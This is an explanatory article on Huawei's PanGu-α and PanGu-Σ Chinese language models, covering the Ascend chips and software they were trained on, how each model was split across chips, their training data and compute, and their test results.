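# Huawei's PanGu-α and PanGu-Σ: large Chinese language models trained on Ascend chips

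## The two models, their makers and the Ascend computing system

PanGu-α and PanGu-Σ are large language models that researchers in China trained on processors from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company. PanGu-α appeared in April 2021 with 207 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) said they believed it was the largest Chinese language model so far. PanGu-Σ followed in March 2023 with 1.085 trillion parameters. Such sizes no longer stand out, since Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released a model with 2.8 trillion in July 2026, according to Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026). Most developers of large models train on chips from the American company Nvidia. The makers of PanGu-α and PanGu-Σ used none, so people still tend to bring up both models when they argue over whether China can manage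 without Nvidia chips.

### What it takes to train a large language model

A language model is a program that estimates how a text continues. It works in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or character; PanGu-α has a vocabulary of 40,000. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write text, software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the parameters, and training means adjusting the parameters until the model gives high probability to the tokens that really do come next in a very large body of text. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N, and parameters θ, training maximises

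L = Σ log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁; θ),

where the sum runs over all N tokens. The same quantity yields the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, its perplexity, which equals exp(−L/N). A model with a perplexity of 16 is on average as unsure of the next token as if it had to choose among 16 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

Both PanGu models are Transformers, the design behind OpenAI's GPT-3 and most language models since. A Transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer first combines information from different positions in the text, a step called attention, and then processes each position separately in a feed-forward network. PanGu-α is a dense model, meaning each token passes through all of its parameters. In a sparse model, some layers contain several interchangeable feed-forward networks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. The model can then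 store far more parameters for the same amount of arithmetic per token. PanGu-Σ has dense layers at the bottom of the stack and sparse ones at the top. It stores about five times as many parameters as PanGu-α, but that ratio is a poor guide to how much calculation went into either model.

For calculation there is a separate rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens.

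The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter in use takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOPs per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds 4 and gives the 6 in the rule. The rule leaves out the arithmetic of comparing positions with one another, which is small for sequences as short as the 1,024 tokens that both PanGu teams used in training. For a sparse model, only the parameters that a token passes through count.

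OpenAI trained GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives roughly 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs. At peak speed, a single Ascend 910, the Huawei chip on which both PanGu models ran, would need some 39 years for that training, and a cluster of 2,048 would need a week. No cluster runs at its peak, because chips wait for data and for one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations, and at 30 per cent the cluster would need more than three weeks.

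Memory is arguably a stronger reason than speed to use many chips, because a model that does not fit in memory cannot run at all, even slowly. Zeng and colleagues estimated that storing PanGu-α takes around 750 gigabytes, while an AI processor of the time had 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory. Training takes several times more, because the chips must also hold each parameter's latest correction and a running record of earlier ones. *PanGu-Σ* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimates 16 terabytes for a model of a trillion parameters, or 16 bytes per parameter. At that rate PanGu-α needs about 3.3 terabytes, which would fill more than a hundred Ascend 910s before storing any intermediate results. The chips therefore have to hold different pieces of one model and exchange results continually, so the links between them matter as well as the speed of each chip.

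### The Ascend system, from the chip upwards

Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in August 2019. Its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the reduced-precision format used for most training calculations, is 256 teraflops (trillion operations a second), according to VentureBeat's *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3* (2021). The chip has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory in the same package as the processor.

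The Ascend 910's peak speed is about twice that of Nvidia's V100 and about four-fifths that of the A100. The V100, from 2017, peaks at 125 teraflops and came with up to 32 gigabytes of memory. Ren and colleagues treat it and the Ascend 910 as equivalent when they estimate how many chips a trillion-parameter model would fill. The A100, from 2020, peaks at 312 teraflops and had 40 gigabytes at launch. Gao (2020), in *The Open Source Ecosystem and Data Sharing Security System*, a set of slides from Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, used the same Ascend-to-A100 ratio for whole clusters, with 256 petaflops for Ascend chips and 312 for A100s. How close a training run comes to these peaks depends heavily on the software.

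The lowest layer of that software is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). A neural network consists mostly of a few kinds of operation, above all the multiplication of large matrices, and CANN supplies routines that carry them out efficiently on an Ascend chip. Nvidia's equivalent is CUDA, and code written directly for CUDA does not run on an Ascend chip without changes. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, long before CANN existed, and by 2021 most of the world's AI software relied on it, even when the programmers had never used it directly.

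Programmers mostly work one level higher, in a framework, which is a library that lets them describe a neural network and then handles the calculations needed to train it. Huawei's framework is MindSpore, which it released as open-source software in 2020. The usual counterpart on Nvidia systems is PyTorch, which came from Facebook (now Meta). For models of PanGu's size, the important component of MindSpore is Auto-parallel, which spreads a model over many chips. The programmer writes the model much as if for a single device and adds short annotations on how to split each operation. Auto-parallel then finds where chips have to exchange data and inserts the communication steps. In 2021, PyTorch users generally used add-on libraries for this, such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed.

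Peng Cheng Laboratory's *PanGu-α Introduction*, the project's web page, presents MindSpore as the first framework in the industry with fully automatic parallelism. There is some doubt about how automatic it was, because Zeng and colleagues specified the split for PanGu-α themselves and listed a program that would search for the best split as future work.

The top level of the system is the cluster. The team trained PanGu-α on Cloud Brain II, a cluster run by Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-backed research institute. Gao's slides list "4K" chips for it. That is consistent with *Pengcheng-PanGu*, a later paper on the model by Zeng, Su and colleagues, which reports scaling the training system to 4,096 processors. At 256 teraflops per chip, the cluster's peak is about one exaflop, or a billion billion operations a second. PanGu-α was trained on 2,048 chips, so it used half of the machine.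 The closest Nvidia-based counterpart is the V100 cluster that Microsoft provided to OpenAI, which used part of it to train GPT-3.

Zeng and colleagues describe the usual layout of such a cluster. Several chips share a server, a switch connects the servers in a rack, and further switches connect the racks. Data moves fastest inside a server, more slowly between servers in a rack, and most slowly between racks, so the pieces of a model that exchange the most data should be placed close together. ModelArts, a Huawei Cloud platform, allocated chips to each job.

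Ren and colleagues trained PanGu-Σ on a smaller cluster of 512 Ascend 910s. The host machines' CPUs, Kunpeng 920s, were also Huawei's own and handled part of the training computation.

Peng Cheng Laboratory calls the combination of MindSpore, CANN, Ascend hardware and ModelArts a "domestic full-stack" system. The term is fair for the design and software, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactured the chip until US export controls ended the arrangement.

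### Who built the models

News coverage in 2021 tended to credit PanGu-α to Huawei alone. VentureBeat, for example, attributed it to "a research team at Chinese company Huawei". The institutions involved describe a joint project, but they differ on whom they put first. On its page, Peng Cheng Laboratory describes a team under its own leadership, with Huawei's MindSpore group, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab (the company's AI research arm) and Peking University as the other main members. MindSpore's headline for its news item *盘古α* (26 April 2021) names Huawei as releasing the model together with Peng Cheng Laboratory, and two Huawei units, Noah's Ark Lab and the Central Software Institute, are listed first among the participants.

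Peng Cheng Laboratory provided the cluster, and Huawei provided the chips and the framework. Peking University's part is harder to separate because some of the researchers belonged to both the university and the laboratory. The later *Pengcheng-PanGu* paper lists five authors. Four give Peng Cheng Laboratory as an affiliation, and two of those four also give Peking University. The fifth, Teng Su, worked at Huawei.

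PanGu-Σ was a company project. Its paper has seventeen authors, all affiliated with Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab or its Distributed and Parallel Software Lab. Six of them also appear on the PanGu-α paper, including Xiaozhe Ren, the first author of the PanGu-Σ paper and one of four equal lead contributors to the PanGu-α paper. PanGu-Σ also started with parameters taken from PanGu-α.

The motive Zeng and colleagues gave in 2021 concerned language, not Nvidia. OpenAI had presented GPT-3 the year before, and the model had drawn attention because it could attempt many tasks without further training on them. Users described a task in the prompt, with either no worked examples (zero-shot) or a few (few-shot). But outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's restricted programming interface, and 92.6 per cent of the words in GPT-3's training text were English. VentureBeat wrongly reported that the text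 was exclusively English, but for a Chinese research group the practical difference was small.

The Chinese alternatives were much smaller. *MindSpore open source framework blessing*, a post by chengxiaoli in Huawei Cloud's developer community that spring, mentions one recent model with 2.6 billion parameters and another, PLUG, with 27 billion. PanGu-α was more than seven times the size of PLUG and somewhat larger than GPT-3. Google had already built a larger model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, but it was sparse. Maria Antoniak, a language-processing researcher at Cornell University, told VentureBeat that the Chinese data set and the extension to Chinese interested her more than the architecture did, though she said that training a model of this size is "always an engineering feat".

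### Other models called Pangu

Huawei has named several models after Pangu, the giant of Chinese creation myth. On 25 April 2021, the day before MindSpore's item on PanGu-α, Huawei (2021) announced a family of commercial Pangu models for language, computer vision, multimodal work and scientific computing at its developer conference in Shenzhen. The language model in this family, Pangu NLP (natural language processing), is a different model from PanGu-α. Huawei described Pangu NLP as the industry's first Chinese language model with 100 billion parameters, about half of PanGu-α's count, and reported that it had taken first place on CLUE, a set of tests of Chinese language understanding. Huawei Cloud's later product page, *Pangu Large Models*, gives the same parameter count.

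Huawei named no partner for the language model in that announcement. Caixin Global identifies Recurrent AI as a partner, a start-up whose co-founder Yang Zhilin later founded Moonshot AI. A profile of Yang by Innovators Under 35, which honours young inventors, also says he released the model jointly with Huawei Cloud.

The press confused PanGu-α with Huawei Cloud's commercial model, which is understandable because the two shared a name and a launch week, and both ran on MindSpore and CANN. Translation added to the confusion. The Chinese term for a model of this class, *qianyi*, means "a hundred billion" but is used loosely for anything of that order, and Gao's slides apply it to PanGu-α as well. The English text of Huawei's announcement, carried in Pipeline's *Huawei Supercharges the Cloud* (2021), describes the commercial model as having "hundred billions of parameters". AI Business' *Huawei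 has created the world's largest Chinese language model* changed this to "hundreds of billions" and took the exact number from the project documentation, which gave PanGu-α's 207 billion, so the article treats a Huawei Cloud product and a joint research model as the same model.

The commercial line has since gone through several generations. Pangu Models 5.5, which Huawei Cloud released in June 2025, included a sparse language model with 718 billion parameters and 256 experts. According to DIGITIMES's *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit* (2026), Huawei presented openPangu 2.0 Pro, with 505 billion parameters, a year later as part of an attempt to revive a brand that had lost ground to Chinese rivals. A claim about "Pangu" without a Greek letter usually concerns this commercial line, whose parameter counts and test scores do not apply to PanGu-α or PanGu-Σ.

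## PanGu-α: 207 billion parameters on 2,048 chips

PanGu-α is a family of three models, with 2.6 billion, 13.1 billion and 207 billion parameters. The name usually refers to the largest, the one that required 2,048 chips, but most of the published test results are for the two smaller models.

### Design and parameter count

Zeng and colleagues followed GPT-3's design closely. All three models are stacks of Transformer layers in which each position can draw only on earlier positions in the text. They differ from GPT-3 only in the top layer, which the team calls the query layer.

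In attention, the model computes a query vector for one position and compares it with key vectors for the positions before it. The better the match, the more information it takes from that position. GPT-3 computes the query in its top layer from the latest token. In PanGu-α's query layer, the query is a learned vector pₙ that stands for the next position, so the match scores are

a = pₙ W_q W_kᵀ Hᵀ,

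where H is the output of the layer below and W_q and W_k are learned matrices. The query therefore encodes which position the model has to fill. Zeng and colleagues wanted this to draw out the next token more explicitly, but they report no comparison with an ordinary top layer, so it is hard to say whether it helped.

The figure of 207 billion follows from the model's dimensions. The largest model has 64 layers and represents each token as a vector of d = 16,384 numbers. Attention in each layer uses four matrices of size d × d. The feed-forward network uses two of size d × 4d, so a layer has 4d² + 8d² = 12d² parameters, and the stack has

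12 × 64 × 16,384² ≈ 206.2 billion.

A table with one vector for each of the 40,000 tokens in the vocabulary adds 0.7 billion parameters, bringing the total to within rounding of the stated 207.0 billion. The totals match only if the query layer is one of the 64, since a 65th layer would add another 3.2 billion. Of the two smaller models, one has 32 layers of width 2,560 and the other has 40 layers of width 5,120.

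### The training corpus

The team started with nearly 80 terabytes of raw text and kept 1.1 terabytes. About 715 gigabytes of that came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. E-books supplied 299 gigabytes, and news, encyclopedias and public data sets together supplied about 85 gigabytes.

The web pages needed the most work. The team discarded any page that was less than 60 per cent Chinese or shorter than 150 characters, along with pages that contained advertising keywords. It also deleted navigation bars and repeated paragraphs and converted traditional characters to simplified ones. Three filters followed:

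- The first removed every document containing more than three words from a hand-made list of 724 sensitive words.
- The second was a spam classifier, which the team trained with 10,000 junk documents picked out by hand.
- The third scored each document for quality, as OpenAI had done for GPT-3, and dropped the low scorers.

Zeng and colleagues say the first filter is meant to remove "harmful or sensitive" web content, but they do not list the words it uses. In China, such word lists commonly cover politics as well as obscenity.

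The standard method for removing near-duplicate documents took more than eight hours on less than 200 megabytes, so the team wrote a distributed version that handled 500 gigabytes in three and a half hours. To choose between cleaning rules, the team had people read samples and also trained a 350-million-parameter model on 30 gigabytes of the cleaned text. The team preferred the rules that gave this model a lower perplexity on a set of high-quality documents.

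The largest model used a data set of about one terabyte, with Common Crawl making up 63 per cent of the training mix. The two smaller ones used 100 gigabytes, with Common Crawl at only 10 per cent. This difference complicates comparison of the three models.

### Splitting the model over 2,048 chips

Training the largest model takes about 3.3 terabytes of memory, not counting intermediate results, but one Ascend 910 has only 32 gigabytes. Zeng and colleagues combined five techniques to get around this limit. Each saves memory or time but requires extra communication or arithmetic.

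In **data parallelism**, the simplest method, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different texts. They average their gradients, the corrections calculated for each parameter, so that all copies stay identical. This speeds up training but doesn't help the model fit in memory.

**Operator-level parallelism** divides the calculations inside a layer, mainly the matrix multiplications. A chip that holds only some of a matrix's columns can compute the corresponding columns of the result on its own. In the next multiplication, each chip produces only a partial sum, and the chips have to add these sums together before continuing. The team's scheme needs two such additions per layer in the forward pass.

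**Pipeline parallelism** assigns different layers to different chips. The first group of chips runs the first few layers and passes its results to the next group. Data moves between groups only after the last layer in each group, but later groups are idle until the first results reach them.

**Optimizer parallelism** removes duplicated storage and work from data parallelism. The optimizer, which updates the model's parameters during training, keeps a running record of past gradients for each one. Under plain data parallelism, every copy of the model stores the whole record. With optimizer parallelism, each copy stores only a share of the record and updates the corresponding parameters.

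**Rematerialisation** saves memory within a single chip. Training normally stores the intermediate results of every layer because computing the gradients requires them. With rematerialisation, the chip discards most of these results and recalculates them when needed. Repeating the whole forward calculation would raise the arithmetic by a third, from about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token to about 8.

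Only three of the five determine the number of chips. The team cut the 64 layers into 16 pipeline stages of four layers, split the matrices in each stage into 8 slices, and divided each batch of text into 16 parts:

16 stages × 8 model slices × 16 data slices = 2,048 chips.

One complete copy of the model thus occupies 16 × 8 = 128 chips, with about 1.6 billion parameters on each. At 16 bytes per parameter, these would take up about 26 of the chip's 32 gigabytes of memory, leaving little room for intermediate results. Optimizer parallelism and rematerialisation reduce memory use without requiring more chips. Optimizer parallelism spreads the optimizer's records over the 16 existing copies of the model, while rematerialisation works within each chip.

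The team matched each split to the speed of the links it would use. The 8 model slices sit on chips in one server, the 16 stages on servers in one rack, and each rack holds a full copy of the model. According to the semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights, an Ascend 910 has three ports that each connect it directly to another chip at 30 gigabytes a second. For larger clusters it has two 100-gigabit Ethernet ports, which together carry 25 gigabytes a second. Gao's slides describe an upgrade of Cloud Brain II's data network from two 25-gigabit links to two 100-gigabit ones, so Peng Cheng Laboratory evidently regarded the network as a bottleneck.

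The order matters because the transfers differ in size and frequency. For one training sequence of 1,024 tokens, a layer outputs 1,024 × 16,384 numbers, or about 34 megabytes at 16 bits each. The chips in a server combine partial sums of that size eight times as the sequence passes through their four layers, and the calculation waits each time. The server then sends the result to the next stage once. Gradients are much larger, at roughly 3 gigabytes per chip, but the racks exchange them only once per training step. Most of that exchange can happen while the chips are still computing other gradients, so using the slowest links for it delays training the least.

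Midway through training, the team moved the largest model from 2,048 chips to 1,024 to free the rest for other experiments. It also cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 1,024. Both changes would fit a layout with 8 copies of the model instead of 16, each still on 128 chips.

### How much computation the training took

Estimates of the training compute differ by a factor of ten, because the sources disagree about how many tokens the largest model processed.

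The low figure is 40 billion tokens. VentureBeat reported it in the week of release, and Ding and Xiao (2023) wrote that the team stopped training at that point in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, a survey of 26 models for the Centre for the Governance of AI. At the usual estimate of six FLOPs per parameter per token, training took 6 × 207 billion × 40 billion ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOPs, about a sixth of GPT-3's total. Ding and Xiao give 5.8 × 10²² in their table and the equivalent of 6.9 × 10²² in their text.

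Zeng and colleagues' tables suggest a much higher figure. In their data mix, public data sets contribute 25.8 billion tokens and make up 10.23 per cent, which implies 252 billion tokens in all. The rows for e-books and news give the same total, but those for Common Crawl and encyclopedias do not. According to Peng Cheng Laboratory's project page, the whole corpus has about 250 billion tokens, so the model would have trained on roughly as much text as the corpus contains. Training would have taken 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, almost exactly as many as GPT-3.

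The training settings imply an even higher total. The settings are 130,000 steps with 2,048 sequences each and another 130,000 with 1,024 each. At 1,024 tokens per sequence, that is 409 billion tokens, which would require 5.1 × 10²³ FLOPs.

The low figure of 40 billion tokens is hard to reconcile with these settings. At the first batch size, that many tokens would take only about 19,000 steps, yet the team reports switching to 1,024 chips at step 130,000. On the other hand, the results look modest for a run as long as the settings suggest. The average training loss, the logarithm of perplexity on the training text, ended at 2.58 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 2.49 for the largest. That is a small gain for sixteen times the parameters, even allowing for the different text. Zeng and colleagues also call their models under-trained, because the losses were still falling when training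 ended.

The number of training tokens cannot be worked out from the running time, because the team reports neither the duration nor its utilisation. At 30 per cent utilisation, 40 billion tokens would take under four days and 409 billion about seven weeks. Training compute is therefore best given as a range of 5 × 10²² to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs. Ding and Xiao cite the early stop as evidence that a shortage of computing power held some Chinese models back, but their argument depends on the true figure being near the bottom of that range.

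### Results for the two smaller models

On web text held back from training, the three models reached perplexities of 19.33, 17.69 and 15.59, from smallest to largest. The larger models did better, but they also differed in training data. The held-back text came from Common Crawl, which made up a far larger share of the largest model's training mix than of the others'. These results can't be compared with GPT-3's, because perplexity per token depends on the language and on how a model divides text into tokens.

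Zeng and colleagues used 16 tasks to compare their 2.6-billion-parameter model with CPM, a Chinese model of the same size from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some tasks required the model to write an answer. For the others, the researchers inserted each possible answer into a template and counted the version with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. They then tested the 13-billion-parameter model on the same tasks. The table gives few-shot scores for eight of them; higher is better.

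| Task | CPM 2.6B | PanGu-α 2.6B | PanGu-α 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMRC2018: questions about a passage | 14.6 | 23.2 | 29.2 |
| DuReader: questions about a passage | 17.9 | 21.4 | 27.7 |
| WebQA: general-knowledge questions | 12.2 | 33.9 | 41.2 |
| CMRC2017: filling in a missing word | 23.5 | 36.3 | 37.9 |
| CMNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 49.3 | 51.2 | 46.2 |
| OCNLI: the same, with other sentences | 44.0 | 46.8 | 46.4 |
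| TNEWS: sorting news by topic | 70.2 | 63.6 | 65.2 |
| CSL: checking keywords against an abstract | 50.5 | 52.0 | 55.7 |

PanGu-α beat CPM on 11 tasks zero-shot and 12 one-shot. Zeng and colleagues claim 14 few-shot wins, but their table shows 13, as do Gao's slides. PanGu-α's advantage was largest on tasks where the model had to write its answer, and CPM remained better at classifying news.

Extra computation probably does not explain the advantage. Ding and Xiao put CPM's training at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the settings for the small PanGu-α imply about 5.7 × 10²⁰. Zeng and colleagues credit their more varied data, which is plausible, but one of the tests, DuReader, is also among the public data sets in the training corpus. Although the team removed the labels, the model may still have seen related text.

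Some of the margins also differ between sources. Gao's slides list CPM's WebQA score as 22.5 instead of 12.2, which cuts PanGu-α's lead by about half. Absolute scores were low. On CMRC2018, the small PanGu-α matched the reference answer exactly in only 5.7 per cent of cases, and on the keyword test both small models did little better than chance.

The 13-billion model improved on the smaller one by about 3 points on average and did better on every task that required writing. It did worse on CMNLI in every setting and on OCNLI in two of three. In both tasks, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Zeng and colleagues note that GPT-3 had shown a similar pattern. The larger model also had a higher perplexity, 19.18 against 16.70, on a test of predicting words from long passages. Its settings imply that it trained on 88 billion tokens, against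 37 billion for the smaller model, so the gains cannot be attributed to size alone.

### What is known about the largest model

Zeng and colleagues report the perplexity of the 207-billion-parameter model but no task scores. They also show selected samples of its writing and say that people would find roughly 90 per cent of its output acceptable in its best uses, which were poetry and couplets, summaries, dialogue and fiction. They do not say how many samples they judged or who judged them. VentureBeat attributed the 90 per cent figure to a "focus group", which the paper does not mention.

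The samples are fluent but uneven. An answer about how to train a cat starts with advice to find it a good owner, moves on to brushing its teeth, and repeats a long clause about the cat eating the wrong things almost word for word. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that such long answers contain irrelevant, repetitive or illogical sentences. VentureBeat noted that the researchers had not tested the model for bias or toxic language.

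Peng Cheng Laboratory says on its project page that the scores are missing because the model takes up terabytes of storage and needs 64 Ascend 910s to run, compared with 8 for the smaller versions. The laboratory promises to evaluate it as soon as possible. The abstract of the follow-up paper, *Pengcheng-PanGu* (2022), reports strong zero-shot and few-shot performance but does not specify which model size achieved it.

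What the laboratory said about releasing the model also differs from what people could download. The Chinese abstract of *Pengcheng-PanGu* calls it the first fully open-source Chinese model of its kind with 200 billion parameters, and Gao's slides mark the code, model and data as open for "200B+13B". The project page, which carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, provides files for the 2.6-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, but lists only a rough size for the largest model and no file.

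The 13-billion-parameter version therefore became more useful in practice. Peng Cheng Laboratory compressed it to run on a single chip, published a way to run it on GPUs, and trained a version for translation between Chinese and other languages. At Huawei, Ren and colleagues used its parameters as the starting point for PanGu-Σ.

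## PanGu-Σ: 1.085 trillion parameters on 512 chips

Ren and colleagues trained PanGu-Σ on a quarter as many chips as the largest PanGu-α used. They built it from the mid-sized PanGu-α, which has about 13 billion parameters, and each token in PanGu-Σ passes through only about that many. This kept the amount of computation manageable, and the main difficulty was storing the rest of the model.

### From 13 billion parameters to a trillion

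Ren and colleagues kept the structure of the lower 32 of the 40 layers in the 13-billion-parameter PanGu-α, and every token still passes through them. In the top 8 layers, they kept the attention step but replaced the single feed-forward network with 640 experts. They put the experts in the top layers because that placement gave the lowest perplexity in trials on smaller models. Each expert started as an exact copy of the network it replaced, so before further training it made no difference which expert handled a token.

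An expert consists mainly of two matrices of size 5,120 × 20,480, or about 210 million parameters. The experts together have

640 × 8 × 2 × 5,120 × 20,480 ≈ 1.074 trillion.

The 32 shared layers and the attention steps of the top 8 layers add 10.9 billion parameters. The table of token vectors brings the total to the stated 1.085 trillion. This table is larger than PanGu-α's because the team added English tokens to the vocabulary and gave program code its own set of vectors.

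The experts in each layer form 40 groups, one for each domain of text. If the groups are equal in size, each has 16 experts per layer. One domain's experts and the shared parts then total about 38 billion parameters, which matches the size Ren and colleagues give for a model extracted for a single domain. Text from one domain never reaches another domain's experts, so deleting the other experts does not change the output for that domain. In 16-bit numbers, the extracted model takes 76 gigabytes and fits on three Ascend 910s, whereas the full model would need 68 chips just to hold its parameters.

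Most of the training text came from four domains: Chinese, English, a mixture of the two, and code in Python and Java. Each had about 76 billion tokens, while the other 36 domains shared about 25 billion. Those 36 covered 26 more languages, six more programming languages, and texts on finance, health, law and poetry. Training began with the four main domains and added the rest in a second stage.

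This makes the parameter count less impressive than it looks. With equal groups, the 36 minor domains hold 90 per cent of the experts, or about 966 billion parameters. An expert in a main domain processed nearly 5 billion tokens on average, but one in a minor domain processed about 43 million. Most of the trillion parameters may therefore have stayed close to the PanGu-α values they started from. Ren and colleagues report no test scores for the minor domains, so it is hard to tell how much those experts learned.

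Even in the main domains, the experts needed a different setting in the optimizer, Adam. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size plus a small constant, ε, which prevents division by zero. Each expert sees few of the tokens in a batch, so its gradients are very small, and an ordinary ε can be so much larger that the expert almost stops learning. The team used an ε of 10⁻²⁰ for the layers with experts and 10⁻⁸ for the rest of the model.

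### Choosing experts without a learned router

Most sparse models have a router, a small trainable component that uses each token's current vector to select an expert for it. Routers tend to overload a few experts, so developers usually add a term to the training objective that rewards an even spread of tokens across experts. The selected expert may also be on any chip in the cluster, so all the chips have to exchange tokens with one another.

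Ren and colleagues replaced the router with a method they call Random Routed Experts (RRE). It works in two steps:

1. A label attached to each training sequence gives its domain, and the domain determines the group of experts.
2. A fixed table assigns the token to one expert in that group according to its ID, its number in the vocabulary.

The team filled the table at random before training, with a separate assignment for each layer and domain. The routing has no parameters to learn and no balancing term to tune, and tokens travel only between chips that hold experts for the same domain. Developers can also add or remove a domain without affecting the other experts.

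The drawback is that context does not affect which expert a token goes to. The English word "bank" goes to the same expert in a given layer whether the text is about rivers or money. The expert still receives information about the context, because attention has already mixed it into the token's vector, but the model cannot develop a separate expert for each meaning. Someone also has to specify the domain in advance, which is awkward for text that belongs to several.

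The load is not perfectly even either. The table gives each expert about the same number of token IDs, but some tokens are far more common than others. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021), which RRE builds on, compared a random table with one balanced by token frequency. The balanced table spread the work more evenly, but perplexity was nearly the same, at 23.22 with the random table and 23.16 with the balanced one.

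Roller and colleagues got encouraging but mixed results when they compared the fixed table with a learned router, Google's Switch Transformer. With 64 experts in a single layer, the fixed table did better, with a perplexity of 23.16 on Reddit discussions against 23.65 for Switch. With five sparse layers of 16 experts each, Switch did slightly better at its best setting, with 23.00 against 23.21. PanGu-Σ looks closer to this five-layer model, since it has 16 experts per domain in each of eight layers. The fixed table also did worse than Switch on Wikipedia text when the vocabulary was very large. Roller and colleagues tested nothing above 4.5 billion parameters, but at that size their method beat another learned router, BASE, throughout training and ran about 11 per cent faster.

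Later work has been less favourable to fixed tables. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), an improved version of BASE consistently outperformed them. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), hash and fixed random routing raised perplexity by only 1.1 to 2.2 points, but the models had about 80 million parameters and the researchers ran each variant once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that still uses this kind of routing, picking experts by token ID in its first several layers.

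Ren and colleagues justify RRE by its speed and convenience. They do not compare its quality with that of a learned router at PanGu-Σ's size, so any loss in quality is unknown.

### Fitting the model into 512 chips

At 16 bytes per parameter, PanGu-Σ needs 17.4 terabytes of memory, more than the 16.4 terabytes available across the cluster's 512 chips. Intermediate results and communication buffers require additional memory. Ren and colleagues estimated that ordinary training would take more than 32 terabytes, or over a thousand chips.

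Of the 16 bytes, the parameter takes 2 and its gradient another 2. The optimizer uses the remaining 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and Adam's two running averages. The chip does not need these for its main calculations, so the team moved them to the servers' ordinary memory, which is much larger, and had the servers' Kunpeng processors carry out the updates. Microsoft researchers had already published this technique, known as offloading, under the name ZeRO-Offload.

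Offloading solved the memory problem but made training unacceptably slow. At every step, the chips had to send gradients for the whole model to the host processors and receive updated parameters back. In 16-bit numbers, that is about 2.2 terabytes each way across the cluster, over links much slower than the chips' own memory. The host processors also had to update each of the trillion parameters.

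Expert Computation and Storage Separation (ECSS) avoids most of this work. It stores the experts in host memory, and at each step MindSpore copies only those that the current batch needs to the chips, then sends back their gradients. The host processors update only these experts. Ren and colleagues give the example of one expert in ten being active, which cuts the work to roughly 10 per cent of the full model's. The proportion is the same in the first training stage if the four main domains have 64 of the 640 experts in each layer. Traffic then falls to about 0.24 terabytes each way. The saving would be smaller in the second stage, when a batch could draw on all 40 groups.

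The team reports that throughput rose 6.3-fold, to 69,905 tokens a second, but describes the baseline in two ways. In the introduction, it is a model with the same dimensions as PanGu-Σ and a conventional mixture-of-experts design, so some of the gain would come from RRE. In the section on the training system, it is PanGu-Σ itself under plain offloading, so the gain would come from ECSS and other software improvements. Either way, the baseline works out at about 11,100 tokens a second, which is slow enough that the training would have taken 11 months.

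### How much computation the training took

Ren and colleagues state neither the training compute nor the utilisation, but both can be calculated from the figures they do report. PanGu-Σ trained on 329 billion tokens, each of which used about 13.1 billion parameters, so the usual rule gives

6 × 13.1 billion × 329 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOPs.

This is about half the lowest estimate for the largest PanGu-α. Training the 13-billion-parameter model that PanGu-Σ started from would add perhaps 0.7 × 10²².

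The run lasted about 100 days. At peak speed, 512 Ascend 910s could have performed 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, so utilisation averaged only about 2 per cent. The reported throughput implies 4 per cent while training was running. Each step processed 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens in 7.5 seconds, but the model's own arithmetic would have taken only 0.3 seconds at peak speed. Rematerialisation, which repeats some calculations to save memory, kept the chips a little busier than these percentages suggest, but they must still have spent most of their time waiting for data or working far below their peak.

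At 69,905 tokens a second, the whole run would have taken 54 days, but it took 100. The paper does not explain the difference. Interruptions probably account for part of it. A saved copy of the model and its optimizer data took up 10 terabytes, and uploading all the pieces at once overloaded the network and made training fail, so the team had to upload them in turns. The second stage may also have run more slowly.

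*Compute-intensive models*, a table by the research group Epoch AI, gives an estimate 18 times as high, at 4.67 × 10²³ FLOPs for the training. Epoch AI multiplied 100 days by 512 chips, a peak of 320 teraflops per chip and an assumed utilisation of 33 per cent. VentureBeat gave the chip's peak as 256 teraflops, but the assumed utilisation affects the estimate far more. At 4.67 × 10²³ FLOPs, every token would have had to pass through about 237 billion parameters, which the design rules out.

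Epoch AI says in its notes that the usual rule cannot be used because the model is sparse. The rule fails only if one counts all 1.085 trillion parameters, which would give almost twice the computation the cluster could have done at peak speed. The lower estimate also puts PanGu-Σ well below 10²³ FLOPs, the threshold for a large-scale model that Epoch AI set in *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024).

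### Chinese and English test results

Ren and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results in several areas. The scores mostly come from extracted models of about 38 billion parameters, not the full trillion-parameter model.

In Chinese, PanGu-Σ was compared on 16 zero-shot tests with ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a 260-billion-parameter model from the Chinese search company Baidu. PanGu-Σ won 11 of them and averaged 64.62 against Titan's 60.66. It also beat the 13-billion-parameter PanGu-α on all 16, which suggests that the extra training and experts helped.

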